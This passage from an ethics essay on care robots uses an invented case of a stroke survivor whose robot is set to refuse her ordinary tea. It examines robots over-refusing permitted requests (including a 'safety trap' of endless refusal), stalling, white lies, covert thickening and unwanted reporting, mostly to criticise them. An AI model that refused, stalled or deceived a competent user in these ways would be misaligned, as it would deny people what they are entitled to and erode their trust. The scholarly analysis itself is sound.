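The same remark could also uncover nothing. "Thursday's when the fresh milk comes," Rosa might say. "I know about my lungs. I'd like a proper cup of tea." If the robot kept probing, she would reasonably conclude that it was waiting for a different answer. Attentiveness now means believing her. She is competent and the risk is hers, so the robot should bring the tea.

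Care ethics can still help with how the robot serves the tea and how the people involved talk about it. The robot can ask Rosa to sit up first, and ask her afterwards how it went. Someone should tell the specialist that she can't stand the thickener, since a thinner grade might be enough. If Rosa is willing, she can tell her daughter about the tea before her daughter finds the cup. The daughter may be less afraid of the tea than of finding her mother collapsed again, as she did after the stroke. Rosa might then offer to drink tea only on afternoons when someone else is in the house. If she decides not to, they would have to live with the disagreement.

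Rosa would soon tire of such questions, as she would of repeated quizzes about the risk. One question about a new habit seems fair, but the robot should then drop the subject unless something changes.

### A design method built on care

van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, turns Tronto's phases into a method called *care-centred value sensitive design*. Value sensitive design is an older approach in which designers consider people's values throughout their work, but critics complained that it gave no grounds for choosing which values to promote. Van Wynsberghe takes them from Tronto, usually calling the fourth one "reciprocity". The method has six steps, which designers could apply to Rosa's drinks as follows:

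1. Before there is a robot, they visit her home and describe how she gets a drink now, including whatever goes badly.
2. They work out who has which role, and where attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity appear. A care worker might notice a change in Rosa's cough while holding the cup.
3. They describe the robot's abilities and appearance. If nobody has built it yet, they use what they have learned to decide what it should be able to do.
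4. They describe the same routine with the robot in it, by watching if possible and by imagining it if not.
5. They compare the two descriptions to see which roles, relationships and values have changed.
6. They recommend changes to the robot, to the way people use it, or to policy.

In Rosa's case, the comparison might show that the robot saves the care worker ten minutes, but that somebody used to listen to Rosa's cough during that time. It might also show a change in her daughter. Van Wynsberghe wants designers to ask whether a robot helps or hinders people in becoming good caregivers. If the robot refuses requests on the daughter's behalf, she never has to hear her mother ask and gets no practice at answering.

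The method applies only when the robot joins a *care practice*, which must respond to a need through a deliberate exchange between the people giving and receiving care. Van Wynsberghe defines a need as something without which a person can't survive or be well, and contrasts water, which people need, with beer, which they merely want. A robot bartender therefore falls outside the method. Tea could count as either a need or a want, because van Wynsberghe leaves open what well-being consists of. A cautious company could classify ordinary tea as a want and never examine Rosa's request. Asking her what she loses by going without tea would be better, and closer to Tronto's view that people have to work out needs together.

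Designers have little experience with the method. Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, knew of no earlier empirical study that had followed it. They interviewed six care workers in Austria and held three workshops, each with a care worker and a care home resident who used cards to discuss good care. They let participants describe good care in their own terms instead of starting from Tronto's values. The five themes they found included negotiation between the people involved, routines that build trust, and care workers' need to look after themselves. Only three residents took part, so the findings mostly reflect the care workers' views, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge.

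In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's-style engineering project at Delft, Landuyt (2026) tried the method inside a robotics company that was working on how a robot should move around people.

Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups meant different things by the same care values. Landuyt also found that the method skips the software-building stage, even though engineers make ethical trade-offs then, often without recording them as such. Twenty people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, then evaluated the robot and judged identical movements differently depending on the care setting.

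### Judging the result by dignity and capabilities

Designers also need a way to tell whether a robot has left its user better off. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, begins with dignity and distinguishes the kind that every human being always has from kinds that treatment by others can damage. The kind most relevant to care robots is *dignity of identity*, the self-respect of a person with a history and a future. A robot could damage it by moving someone without permission, as if moving an object.

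Sharkey finds these distinctions too untidy to serve as a test and turns to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten *capabilities*, the things a person must be able to do and be in order to live with dignity. They include bodily health, planning one's own life, relationships with others, play, and control over one's environment. The opportunity matters, whether or not the person takes it. Someone fasting and someone starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, a log of Rosa's drinks would look the same whether she drank thickened tea because she prefers to be careful or because the robot would bring nothing else.

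Nussbaum's list of capabilities is less helpful when they conflict. Ordinary tea might threaten Rosa's health, but banning it reduces her control over her own life. Nussbaum generally resists trading one capability for another, while Sharkey thinks some trade-offs are unavoidable. A robot that stops a person with dementia from leaving the house restricts their freedom, but may let them live at home for longer. That defence is much weaker for Rosa because she can weigh the trade-off herself.

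Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, also find that considering capabilities does not settle the question. They propose asking how being with other people affects someone's sense of dignity. Robots would then be most welcome for tasks that people normally do alone, such as using the toilet, where having a human helper can be embarrassing. Tea is different because many people like to drink it in company. A robot that fetches it could free a care worker to sit with Rosa, but it could also give the care home a reason not to send anyone.

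### When care becomes control

The daughter would rightly say that she set the rule because she cares, so care ethics could strengthen her position. The encyclopedia article *Care* notes that care ethics may encourage solutions that give relatives more authority. Tronto herself names paternalism as one of the two main dangers of care, alongside favouring the people closest to us.

One reply is that care isn't complete until the person receiving it has responded. Bennett, a philosopher of education, attributes a stronger claim to Tronto, Noddings and Kittay, that an action counts as caring only if the person cared for recognises it as care. On that view, the daughter's rule isn't care while Rosa rejects it. Bennett disputes the claim, which doesn't easily account for the care of people in comas, who can't recognise anything. But Rosa's objection to the rule doesn't depend on the claim, because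 people can wrong each other even when they act out of love.

Disabled writers have made a more basic criticism. Jenny Morris argued in *Care or Empowerment?* (1997) that the ideology of caring had led people to see disabled people as powerless. Two years earlier, the philosopher Anita Silvers had warned that replacing equality with care could make paternalism worse. Both would probably be suspicious of a robot that responded to a request for tea by asking about the person's feelings.

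*From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, whose authors include disabled researchers, offers a way to keep the relationships without the control. It proposes *relational sovereignty*, a disabled person's recognised authority to choose when to act alone, when to rely on others, and on what terms. The question for designers changes from "Can they do it?" to "Do they get to decide?" The paper sorts arrangements by whether another person helps and by who sets the terms. Applied to Rosa, the result looks like this:

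| | Others set the terms | Rosa sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| No human help | The robot brings only the drinks her daughter allows | The robot brings the drink she asks for |
| Human help | A care worker decides when she may have tea | She asks her daughter to sit with her while she drinks |

*Dependence* here means lacking power over the terms of one's care, so Rosa could be just as dependent on a robot as on a care worker. The paper cites a smartwatch system that was meant to make children more autonomous but reduced their parents' involvement even when the children wanted it. It also argues that users should define success, which for Rosa might mean more good afternoons, even if the daughter might count months without pneumonia.

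One researcher selected the reviewed papers, all in English, for their relevance to social life and theory, so the argument isn't based on a survey of what disabled people want from robots. It also leaves open how much danger others must help a person face. But it does answer the worry that care can be a form of control, because Rosa can welcome her daughter's concern without letting her command the robot.

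### When talking doesn't settle it

Suppose Rosa and her daughter have talked twice and understand each other, but the daughter still thinks the tea could kill her mother. The robot must either bring the tea or not. Edwards (2009) distinguishes three versions of care ethics and finds problems with all of them. The least serious is that they are hard to tell apart from other approaches to health care ethics. Van Wynsberghe accepts that care ethics provides a starting point, not an equation, and that people must then weigh consequences and duties.

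Tronto argues that every caring institution, including the family, needs a recognised place to argue about needs. This is good advice for Rosa's household, where the argument currently takes place through a settings screen. But any such arrangement still needs a default for when talking fails. Care ethics doesn't supply one, so the robot has to fall back on Rosa's authority over risks to herself.

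### Can a robot care?

Sharkey writes that robots cannot have real compassion, empathy or understanding, and worries about older people who are looked after mainly by robots. Van Wynsberghe doubts that a robot can be a moral agent, but thinks one with enough artificial intelligence might someday take part in a reciprocal exchange with the person it helps.

Rosa's robot can bring her a drink competently without caring about her. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for good care* describes robots supporting caregivers in heavy, repetitive or time-consuming tasks, which is a realistic role for Rosa's robot. The robot's sympathetic manner becomes a problem if it convinces everyone that somebody is paying attention to her. On the Thursday when Rosa said she minded drinking alone, the robot's question helped only because her daughter then came. If her answer had gone into a log that nobody read,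 Rosa would have told only the robot and still had tea alone.

### What a designer can use

A ranking of values, such as Sorell and Draper's preference for autonomy, determines what a robot should do once a conflict is clear. Care ethics is more useful for finding out what the conflict is about and for checking on people afterwards. The settings screen could ask the daughter what she fears as well as what she wants to forbid. "Pneumonia" and "choking while she's alone" call for different precautions, and if someone is sitting with Rosa, the second fear no longer applies.

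Tronto points out that the usual labels, "care giver" and "care receiver", leave out the people who notice needs and take responsibility for meeting them. The designer could therefore require that a named person receive Rosa's complaints about her drinks and have the power to act on them. Rosa should choose that person, who might not be her daughter.

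## What the robot can do besides obey or refuse

When Rosa asks for ordinary tea, a care worker can do more than bring it or say no. The worker might sit Rosa up first, ask what the specialist told her about thin drinks, or phone the specialist. A robot can do these things only if its designers have provided for them.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot receives commands, some of them risky, and picks one of seven actions. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a reason, with a reason and sympathy, or with a safer suggestion. Kuzmenko and Shvai warn that refusing too often erodes people's trust, yet their robot has no option to do what the person asked in a safer way, which would often be the best response to Rosa. It also can't contact anyone else.

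A fuller range of responses to Rosa's request could look like this:

| Response | What the robot does | What it costs Rosa | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | It brings the tea | Nothing beyond the risk she has accepted | She has made an informed decision and nothing has changed |
| Comply with a safeguard | It asks her to sit up, suggests small sips, and checks that someone is within call | A little time and fuss | The safeguard reduces the risk and is easy for her to accept |
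| Explain and confirm | It repeats what the specialist said and asks whether she still wants the tea | A minute, and her patience if it happens every day | This is her first request, or there is new information |
| Delay and ask a named person | It phones someone she has chosen | Time, and some privacy, because that person learns what she asked for | There is a specific sign that she may not be able to decide |
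| Decline without hindering | It won't fetch the tea, but offers to phone someone who might | Possibly the whole drink | Fetching it would endanger someone else, or the robot can't do it safely |
| Block | It locks the cupboard or takes away a cup that a visitor has brought | The drink, and control over her own home | Someone else is in immediate danger, such as a child reaching for the hot cup |
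| Report | It tells her daughter or the specialist about the tea | Privacy, and perhaps her trust in the robot | She has agreed to it, or there is an emergency |

A safeguard can turn into a refusal. Sitting up is almost no trouble for Rosa, so the robot can reasonably insist on it. Having someone in the flat would bring help sooner if she choked, but if nobody comes until six, insisting on this means refusing her the tea until then. Owen and Meyer (2009), in *Minimising the use of 'restraint' in care homes*, describe lighter precautions that staff in England had worked out. When one resident went out alone to buy alcohol, staff rang the shop if she was gone for more than 15 minutes. Staff also let some unsteady residents get up by themselves, watched from a distance, and stepped in only if a resident began to lose their balance. Rosa's robot could likewise hand her the cup, move across the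 room, and call for help if she choked.

The robot should limit any delay and tell Rosa how long it will wait for an answer. It should also tell her that her daughter made the rule, so that Rosa knows whom to talk to if she disagrees with it.

The difference between declining and blocking matters a great deal to people who can walk. If a robot declines to make them tea, they can make it themselves, but if it locks the cupboard, they can't. Rosa, who can't walk, goes without tea in both cases unless somebody else brings it.

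### When refusal amounts to restraint

Because of this, refusing Rosa may be a form of restraint. The argument has four steps:

1. Adults who can walk to the kettle are free to drink ordinary tea against medical advice.
2. Rosa's disability does not remove that freedom.
3. The robot is her only means of getting the tea.
4. So if the robot refuses because of someone else's rule, it takes away a freedom that she is entitled to.

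The conclusion fits how care organisations use the word. The Restraint Reduction Network's *Types of Restrictive Practice* includes "stopping someone doing something they want to do" in its definition. Owen and Meyer use a similar definition and list taking away walking aids as a restraint. Ireland's health service, the HSE, lists the removal of mobility aids as a direct restriction. A resident told Owen and Meyer that some carers moved her walking frame aside so that they could sit down, then forgot to put it back. This left her unable to walk, though nobody had forbidden it. Rosa's daughter has done something similar on purpose.

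She could again reply that freedom from interference gives nobody a claim to assistance. That principle protects people from having to make tea against their conscience, but a robot has no such claim to be left alone. Rosa also already has the robot, and her daughter's setting stops it from doing something it would otherwise do for her. This is like taking away a neighbour's walking frame to keep him in his chair, which restrains him even if nobody had to buy him the frame.

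The reply works better when nobody has taken anything away. A feeding robot that can't boil water doesn't restrain its user. The case is harder if the maker sells the robot with a permanent ban on thin drinks. Rosa has lost nothing compared with her life before the robot, but she has lost her tea compared with what the same machine would do without the ban. The second comparison seems better, because otherwise a company could escape the charge of restraint just by adding its restrictions before the sale. But it should apply only to limits meant to control what the user does, and not, for example, to a gripper that can't hold a hot cup steadily.

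The third step fails if Rosa has other ways to get tea. If a care worker who will make it arrives at four, a refusal at half past three delays her tea by half an hour. But if the next visitor is her daughter, or a care worker who follows the same rule, she has no alternative. A designer can also build an alternative into the machine. The robot could decline to fetch the cup by itself but still let Rosa steer the arm to it, as users of commercial wheelchair arms do. That might be very slow, but it would let the robot decline without hindering her.

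Even if the argument succeeds, a refusal can still be right. Owen and Meyer accept that some restraint is justified, and a robot that won't carry boiling water past a child restrains Rosa for a good reason. But the daughter would hardly need a reason for her rule if it merely withheld a favour, whereas a restraint has to meet conditions like those in the Medicaid regulation. The same goes for a care home that sets all its robots to refuse thin drinks to anyone who has had a stroke. NHS England's *Identifying restrictive practice* counts a service's blanket restrictions as restrictive practices, and notes that staff may not recognise them as restrictive.

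### Intelligent disobedience

Roboticists use the term *intelligent disobedience* for cases where an assistive robot should refuse a command because carrying it out would defeat the person's own wider aims. The model is the guide dog, which will not step into the road when a car is coming, even if its blind handler tells it to. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) proposed building a robot that could do the same, to work out what care robots in general would need.

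In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) apply a five-step account of intelligent disobedience to an invented resident called Mohammed. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the care home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes, from another room.

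1. *Global objectives* are the robot's standing aims. Here the aim is to protect Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. *Local objectives* are what the person wants at the moment. Mohammed wants to relax.
3. *Plan recognition* means working out how the person intends to get it. The robot offers chewing gum, which is already in the room. When Mohammed insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke.
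4. The *consistency check* compares this plan with the objectives. Smoking could make his breathing worse, although a refusal could make his depression worse.
5. *Mediation* means resolving the conflict, for example by asking for clarification, suggesting another plan or refusing. The robot says that it can't fetch the bag, and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

The third step is shaky. As Paster and colleagues point out, Mohammed might want the bag because his phone is in it. The robot's model leaves out this possibility because the only ways of relaxing it contains are gum, meditation and cigarettes. The ban on smoking protects other residents from smoke and fire, so the robot shouldn't light a cigarette for him indoors. But fetching a bag is not smoking, and the ban is a weak reason to keep a man from his own belongings.

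The first step causes more trouble for cases like Rosa's. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes "complete cooperation and value alignment" between robot and person. In their example, it assumes that Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, though he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, still recommends starting from fully aligned objectives, because weighing one person's aims against shared ones is much more complicated. This is sensible for a robot that guides people across roads, but when a caregiver's rule conflicts with a user's request, it ignores the disagreement about objectives that the robot has to arbitrate.

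The comparison with a guide dog therefore fails for someone who takes a risk knowingly. The handler wants to cross the street safely but doesn't know about the car, and would stop if a passer-by shouted a warning. Rosa already knows about the danger to her lungs, and telling her again doesn't change what she wants.

A mathematical version makes the difference easier to see. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, describe a game in which a handler proposes an action and a guide either obeys or disobeys. Each possible action reaches the goal, harms the handler, or does neither. The handler can recognise the actions that reach the goal but can't tell which of the others are harmful, while the guide can tell all three kinds apart. The handler scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The guide scores as follows:

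| Proposed action | Guide obeys | Guide disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0 | −1 |
| Harms the handler | −1 | +1 |
| Does neither | 0 | −1 |

If a safe route to the goal exists, the handler reaches it when both play their best, even though the guide earns nothing for it. But the game doesn't allow for an action that both reaches the goal and may do harm, such as giving Rosa tea. If the designers classify tea as harmful, no action leads to her goal, and the robot earns a point every time it refuses her. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*, in which the guide can go on preventing harm forever while the person never gets what they want.

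Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, come closer to what Rosa needs. They want a robot to give reasons whenever it refuses. The user could then override a refusal based on danger to the user, but not one based on danger to other people. In one of their examples, a robot won't bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. They think rejecting this refusal is more acceptable than rejecting a robot taxi's refusal to make an illegal U-turn.

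Yet they also say that a blind person should not be able to override a robot guide dog that has stopped for a speeding car. This looks inconsistent, since the user is the one in danger there too. Mill's example of the unsafe bridge suggests a way to reconcile the two positions, because a robot has plenty of time to warn the user while a kettle boils but may have none at a kerb.

Intelligent disobedience can still help Rosa when the robot has noticed something she hasn't, such as that the tea is scalding or that she has slid down in her chair. Stopping to tell her would serve her own aims. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) likewise describes an assistive robot as an extension of its handler's desires, which rebels only when this "aligns with the objectives of the human". By that standard, enforcing the daughter's rule against Rosa's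 informed wishes is simply disobedience. The robot may also misjudge Rosa's objectives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when a robot's model of a person is wrong, deferring to the person can work better than acting on the model.

### Persuasion, stalling and deception

Even if the robot always brings the tea, it can wear Rosa down first. ARIIA's *Restrictive practices*, guidance from an Australian aged care research body, does not count warning someone about a risk as restraint, but it does count persuasion or pressure, white lies, threats, and offers made to get someone to comply. The Restraint Reduction Network's poster *Psychological restraint* (2023) also lists persuasion and intimidation.

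Taken literally, this would mean that a friend who gives Rosa a good argument is restraining her, which seems too broad. Under the network's own, more useful test, restraint happens when people feel they have no choice but to comply. Rosa would probably feel this sooner with the robot than with a friend, because she depends on the robot for her next drink.

Repeated objections are a particular danger. The Restraint Reduction Network's *Psychological Restraint Animation Reflection* (2023), a worksheet for staff, lists "repetitive, constant, low-level pressure" as a sign of psychological restraint. A robot could object to Rosa's tea every day in the same pleasant voice, without getting tired or embarrassed as a care worker eventually would.

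This would also make the robot less safe. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon explains that people may ignore a robot or switch it off if they find its interruptions badly judged or too frequent. Rosa might then miss a warning that the oven is on. Menon suggests dropping or delaying alerts that aren't critical to safety. The warning about tea does concern safety, but Rosa learns nothing new from it once she has heard and answered it.

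One objection per decision seems about right, as does one question about a new habit. The robot can raise the matter again if, for example, she starts coughing at night, or on a review date she has agreed to. She should also be able to ask for the explanation whenever she likes. Mirsky cites a study in which people working with automated agents trusted them more and performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when explanations came in a fixed sequence.

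How the robot words its objections matters as much as how many it makes. "This could kill you, and your daughter would never get over it" uses fear and guilt. An honest warning would say that thin drinks may enter Rosa's lungs and cause pneumonia, which can be fatal, and that clinicians disagree about how much thickening helps. Leaving out the disagreement might make the warning more effective, but Rosa would be deciding on a one-sided account.

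A *nudge* steers people by changing how a choice is presented, while leaving every option open. The robot might mention thickened tea first when it asks what Rosa would like. This is fairly harmless if she can just as easily say "ordinary". Putting the thickened cup nearer to her would be a nudge for most people, but if Rosa can reach only the nearer cup, the robot has made the choice for her.

*Stalling* is a way of refusing without saying so. If the robot tells Rosa for forty minutes that the kettle is nearly ready, she can't object to the refusal because the robot hasn't told her it is refusing. One care worker told Owen and Meyer that staff who promise to help a resident later must keep the promise so that the resident doesn't feel deceived. Likewise, a robot that promises tea in ten minutes should bring it by then.

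Outright deception is sometimes kind. Owen and Meyer describe a trick staff used when a resident who was at serious risk outside had left the building. A staff member crossed the road, went ahead, and walked back towards the resident as if by chance. She said she was on her way to work and invited the resident to come along. This may spare a confused person a frightening struggle, but it is still a white lie of the kind ARIIA lists.

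Rosa isn't confused, and the robot can tell her the truth. If it claimed the tea had run out, or slipped thickener into her cup and called the drink ordinary, she would have no chance to object. Once she found out, she would have good reason to doubt its warnings, including the ones she needs.

### Telling other people

Bringing Rosa the tea and telling someone about it are separate decisions. She might want the tea but not want others to know about it. Her consent to having a robot, or even to letting it record her drinks, doesn't settle who may see the record.

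*Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) draws on 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers. The participants discussed invented cases, including one about Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers who isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves around. Her robot could reveal this. One professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse could look at a print-out together, which would be less invasive than having the robot contradict her.

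Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to information about them, and revisiting those decisions at intervals. For example, someone might agree that carers can get information from the robot only while she is present. Rosa could let the specialist see a monthly record of her drinks and coughing, and let her daughter hear only about emergencies. When the robot calls someone to ask whether Rosa can decide for herself, that call needs the same kind of agreement, because asking about the tea reveals that she wants it.

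She also needs to know what role the robot has. If it is an extension of the healthcare team, Jenkins and Draper think it may legitimately report that someone isn't following advice. If it is a companion, people may stop confiding in it once they learn that it passes things on. The older participants were the most open to this kind of monitoring, which surprised Jenkins and Draper, although some called it unethical or "Big Brotherish". A robot can have both roles, but it shouldn't encourage Rosa to confide in it as a companion and then report what she says to the healthcare team.

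Relatives can reasonably complain if the robot doesn't tell them what it does. A daughter who made her mother's drinks would know what was in them, and she loses that knowledge when a silent robot takes over. Jenkins and Draper worry that relatives who feel displaced may become resentful, and that the older person's care would suffer. But a visiting daughter sees only part of her mother's day, while a robot could report all of it. Rosa's daughter can ask her mother about the tea, and Rosa can decide how much to say.

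Relatives have a stronger claim in another invented case, that of Louis, who is 75, falls often, and doesn't let his robot alert the relatives who care for him. After one fall he couldn't get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to provide extra care. Jenkins and Draper argue that carers' interests can sometimes take priority over the older person's. Their argument is more convincing for a fall like this than for a cup of tea, because Louis needs help straight away. By the same reasoning, Rosa's daughter has a better claim to hear about a fever than about what her mother drank.

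Jenkins and Draper go further and conclude that limiting older people's autonomy in the short term can be right if it protects their autonomy in the longer term. Pneumonia could leave Rosa less able to run her own life. But to justify reporting her tea on these grounds, someone would have to show that the reports made pneumonia less likely. They might instead lead her to ask a visitor for tea and drink it without the robot watching her posture.

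Reporting can also become a threat. If the robot said "I'll bring it, but I'll have to tell your daughter," some people would give up the tea to avoid the quarrel. The robot should therefore bring the tea whether or not Rosa agrees to a report.

If Rosa's daughter asks the robot directly whether Rosa has been drinking tea, it shouldn't lie. It can say that she would have to ask Rosa. It should give the same answer on days when Rosa has had no tea, or the daughter will soon learn that this answer means yes.

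### Emergencies, suicidal intent and coercion

If Rosa is choking or struggling to breathe, the robot should call for help at once without asking her permission. It should tell the people who come what she drank. Rosa should hear about this when the robot arrives in her home, so that it doesn't surprise her later.

An emergency can also be a reason to relax a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. Suppose Rosa's thickener runs out on a very hot evening and nobody can come until morning. Drinking nothing might then be more dangerous than sipping water, so the robot should try to contact a clinician, not just repeat that thin drinks are forbidden.

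Suspected suicidal intent, by contrast, is a reason to withhold the tea. Rosa accepts some risk of dying because she wants the tea. If she said she wanted it because she hoped it would kill her, the robot should hold it back for the moment and ask her plainly what she meant. She may only have been joking, and a robot that raised the alarm at every grim remark would teach her to stop making them. Unless her answer rules out suicidal intent, the robot should stay with her, offer a thickened drink, and contact someone who can talk to her and decide what to do, even if she hasn't agreed to such calls. Once that person has spoken to her and found no such intent, she should be able to have tea again on the same terms as before.

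Coercion is harder to detect, because the person applying it may be in the room. A visitor might tell Rosa to ask for ordinary tea because he can't be bothered to thicken it. Her request would sound the same as on any other day, even though he had made the choice. If her answers change when he arrives, the robot can wait until he has gone and ask her again. If she seems afraid of him, it should contact the person she has named for such problems, unless he is that person.

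Pressure can also keep Rosa from asking. If she asks for tea every afternoon except when her daughter visits, the robot can ask Rosa why, but only once and after the daughter has left.

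## What users, relatives and care staff say

Most of the answers so far come from philosophers, regulators and engineers, but researchers have also put conflicts like Rosa's to older people, relatives and care workers. Their replies can show what people would tolerate from a robot, and sometimes include points a philosopher would miss. However, most of these studies describe an imaginary robot to people who have never lived with one.

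### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

Sorell and Draper's argument that autonomy should normally come first was philosophical, and they wanted to know whether potential users would agree without having heard it. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report the wider results of the 21 ACCOMPANY focus groups that Jenkins and Draper used in their work on monitoring. Older people, unpaid caregivers such as relatives and friends, and paid care workers met in separate groups. They discussed four invented users of a Care-O-bot, all living alone:

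| User | What the user wants | What others want |
|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78, has leg ulcers | To stay in her chair while the robot fetches her drinks | Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen with the robot |
| Frank, 89, is frail | To talk about fishing with his one old friend | His daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online fishing forum |
| Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke | A robot that does what she asks, however she asks | Someone has programmed it to withhold help until she says please and thank you |
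| Louis, 75, falls about once a week | To get up by himself, and to play poker online | His daughters-in-law want an alert at every fall and a block on the poker site |

Participants mostly treated these cases as practical problems and looked for a solution both sides could accept. Older people tended to suggest compromises, such as letting Frank try the forum and dropping the idea if he didn't like it. Unpaid caregivers relied on persuasion. Paid caregivers talked about negotiation, for example letting Marie choose when to walk so that she wouldn't miss her favourite programme. Some of the persuasion was dishonest. One participant suggested opening the forum on Frank's screen and pretending to have pressed the wrong button.

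The groups differed more about what should happen if no agreement was possible. Older people generally thought the user's wishes should prevail, and unpaid caregivers expected to have to give in. Paid caregivers accepted that they couldn't force anyone, but they conceded less. One would have told Louis that fall alerts were "the bare minimum", and that without them staff could no longer support him at home. Whether this is negotiation or a threat depends on whether staff really couldn't support him without the alerts.

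Participants favoured autonomy most when a robot tried to improve people's habits. Reminders to take prescribed medicine were fairly uncontroversial, but participants were much less comfortable with a robot that tried to prevent smoking, drinking, inactivity or a poor diet, because they doubted that it should limit anyone's freedom to take risks with their own health. Rosa's rule partly resembles both cases, since a clinician prescribed the thickened drinks but the robot enforces the prescription by restricting what she can have.

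The robot that withheld help from Nina alarmed several people, and one older participant called it "awful". In Marie's case, participants worried that she would become dehydrated if she and the robot reached a standoff over who should fetch the drink. They had noticed that Marie depends on the robot, and the same dependence makes a refusal to Rosa look like restraint.

When Louis fell, the predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should summon help, whatever he wanted. Participants would let him choose whom it called and give him time to get up first (one care worker suggested ten minutes), but they would not let him switch the alert off. Some also thought it acceptable for his family to replace his walking sticks with a frame, or to stop the robot from opening gambling sites, because he could still walk with the frame and gamble some other way.

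These exceptions don't easily apply to Rosa's tea. An alert brings Louis a visitor he can send away once he is off the floor, but if the robot refuses Rosa, she goes without her drink and has nothing to decline. Participants accepted the gambling block because Louis had other ways to gamble, while Rosa may have no other way to get tea. Their reasoning therefore seems to favour bringing it, although none of the stories involved a swallowing problem, and the risk of fatal pneumonia might have changed some participants' minds.

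Many participants thought that a public authority that had paid for a robot could reasonably give it to someone else if the user wouldn't cooperate with the robot's efforts to keep them active. Draper and Sorell would add safeguards, including a trial period, a chance for the user to see and discuss the evidence, and a trial withdrawal to show what life would be like without the robot. Even with these safeguards, losing the robot would be worse for Rosa than for Marie, who could go back to fetching her own drinks.

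Draper and Sorell coded the English transcripts themselves, looking partly for six values they had already proposed. They had also written the stories to bring those values into conflict, so the values were likely to turn up in the discussions. They acknowledge this bias. They deliberately give no counts, so their statement that participants "tended to agree" is a judgement about the discussions, not a measurement. The discussions did shift their own view a little, and they concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

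### Alcohol, junk food and the robot's owner

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, polled people on a question much closer to Rosa's. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results, based on 325 responses. In one story, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too unwell to fetch things, asks her robot for an alcoholic drink although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, asks for junk food. A stroke has paralysed his right side, and his doctor has recommended a healthy diet to reduce the risk of another stroke.

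In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said that the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Among those who thought that a patient's own robot should always comply, almost half switched to "never" if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

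One explanation is that respondents took ownership as a sign of what the patient had agreed to. They may have imagined that a hospital's robot came with a treatment plan the patient had accepted, which would make it more like a visiting nurse. Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups reasoned similarly, and one said that a robot offering Louis poker would be like a nurse suggesting a game. If respondents were thinking this way, Rosa's daughter would gain no special authority by buying her the robot as a present. But some respondents meant ownership literally. One wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property, which would make Rosa's claim to tea depend on who owns the robot.

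Open Roboethics sorted the comments by whether they favoured personal autonomy, put the patient's health and welfare first, or looked for a compromise. One person proposed a robot that would object once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together, which would have avoided much of the trouble in Rosa's household.

Emma's case is a poor guide to Rosa's in one respect, because addiction can raise doubts about whether someone is able to decide whether to drink. Jack's case is closer to Rosa's. The respondents also chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in robots than most people. The results don't separate out the views of people who depend on care.

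The following year, Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, researchers in Bristol and Hamburg, asked readers of the same website to consider an elderly woman called Annie, who refuses to take her medication. Their questionnaire, introduced in Robohub's *Survey* (2016), describes various consequences for her health and asks which robot actions would be permissible in each case. This design is better than a single yes-or-no question because it can show how serious the danger must be before people accept interference. But the story begins by saying that the robot's primary duty is to guarantee Annie's safety and well-being, and accepting that premise already favours overruling her. The respondents to this survey selected themselves too.

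### Refusing therapy and walking back alone

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a nursing home robot that would find residents, remind them about therapy and accompany them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they talked about what mattered at each stage of the journey and then chose the three most important values from 14 cards. The researchers also ran two focus groups, and the one for residents included a real robot.

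Every group agreed that a resident could refuse to go. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to change the person's mind first. "It should motivate but not decide," said one relative. A therapist explained that staff always try at least twice and judge from the person's reaction whether another sentence or two might help. The therapist wasn't sure a robot could pick up such nuances.

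Staff also wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused, so they could step in. This seems reasonable for therapy, but it could make refusing tiring, because a resident who had turned down the robot twice might then have to turn down a caregiver and a therapist.

After the session, some residents preferred to return to their rooms without the robot. One didn't want to have to tell it where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff may be unable to find them afterwards. The caregiver said that "safety comes first" in such cases.

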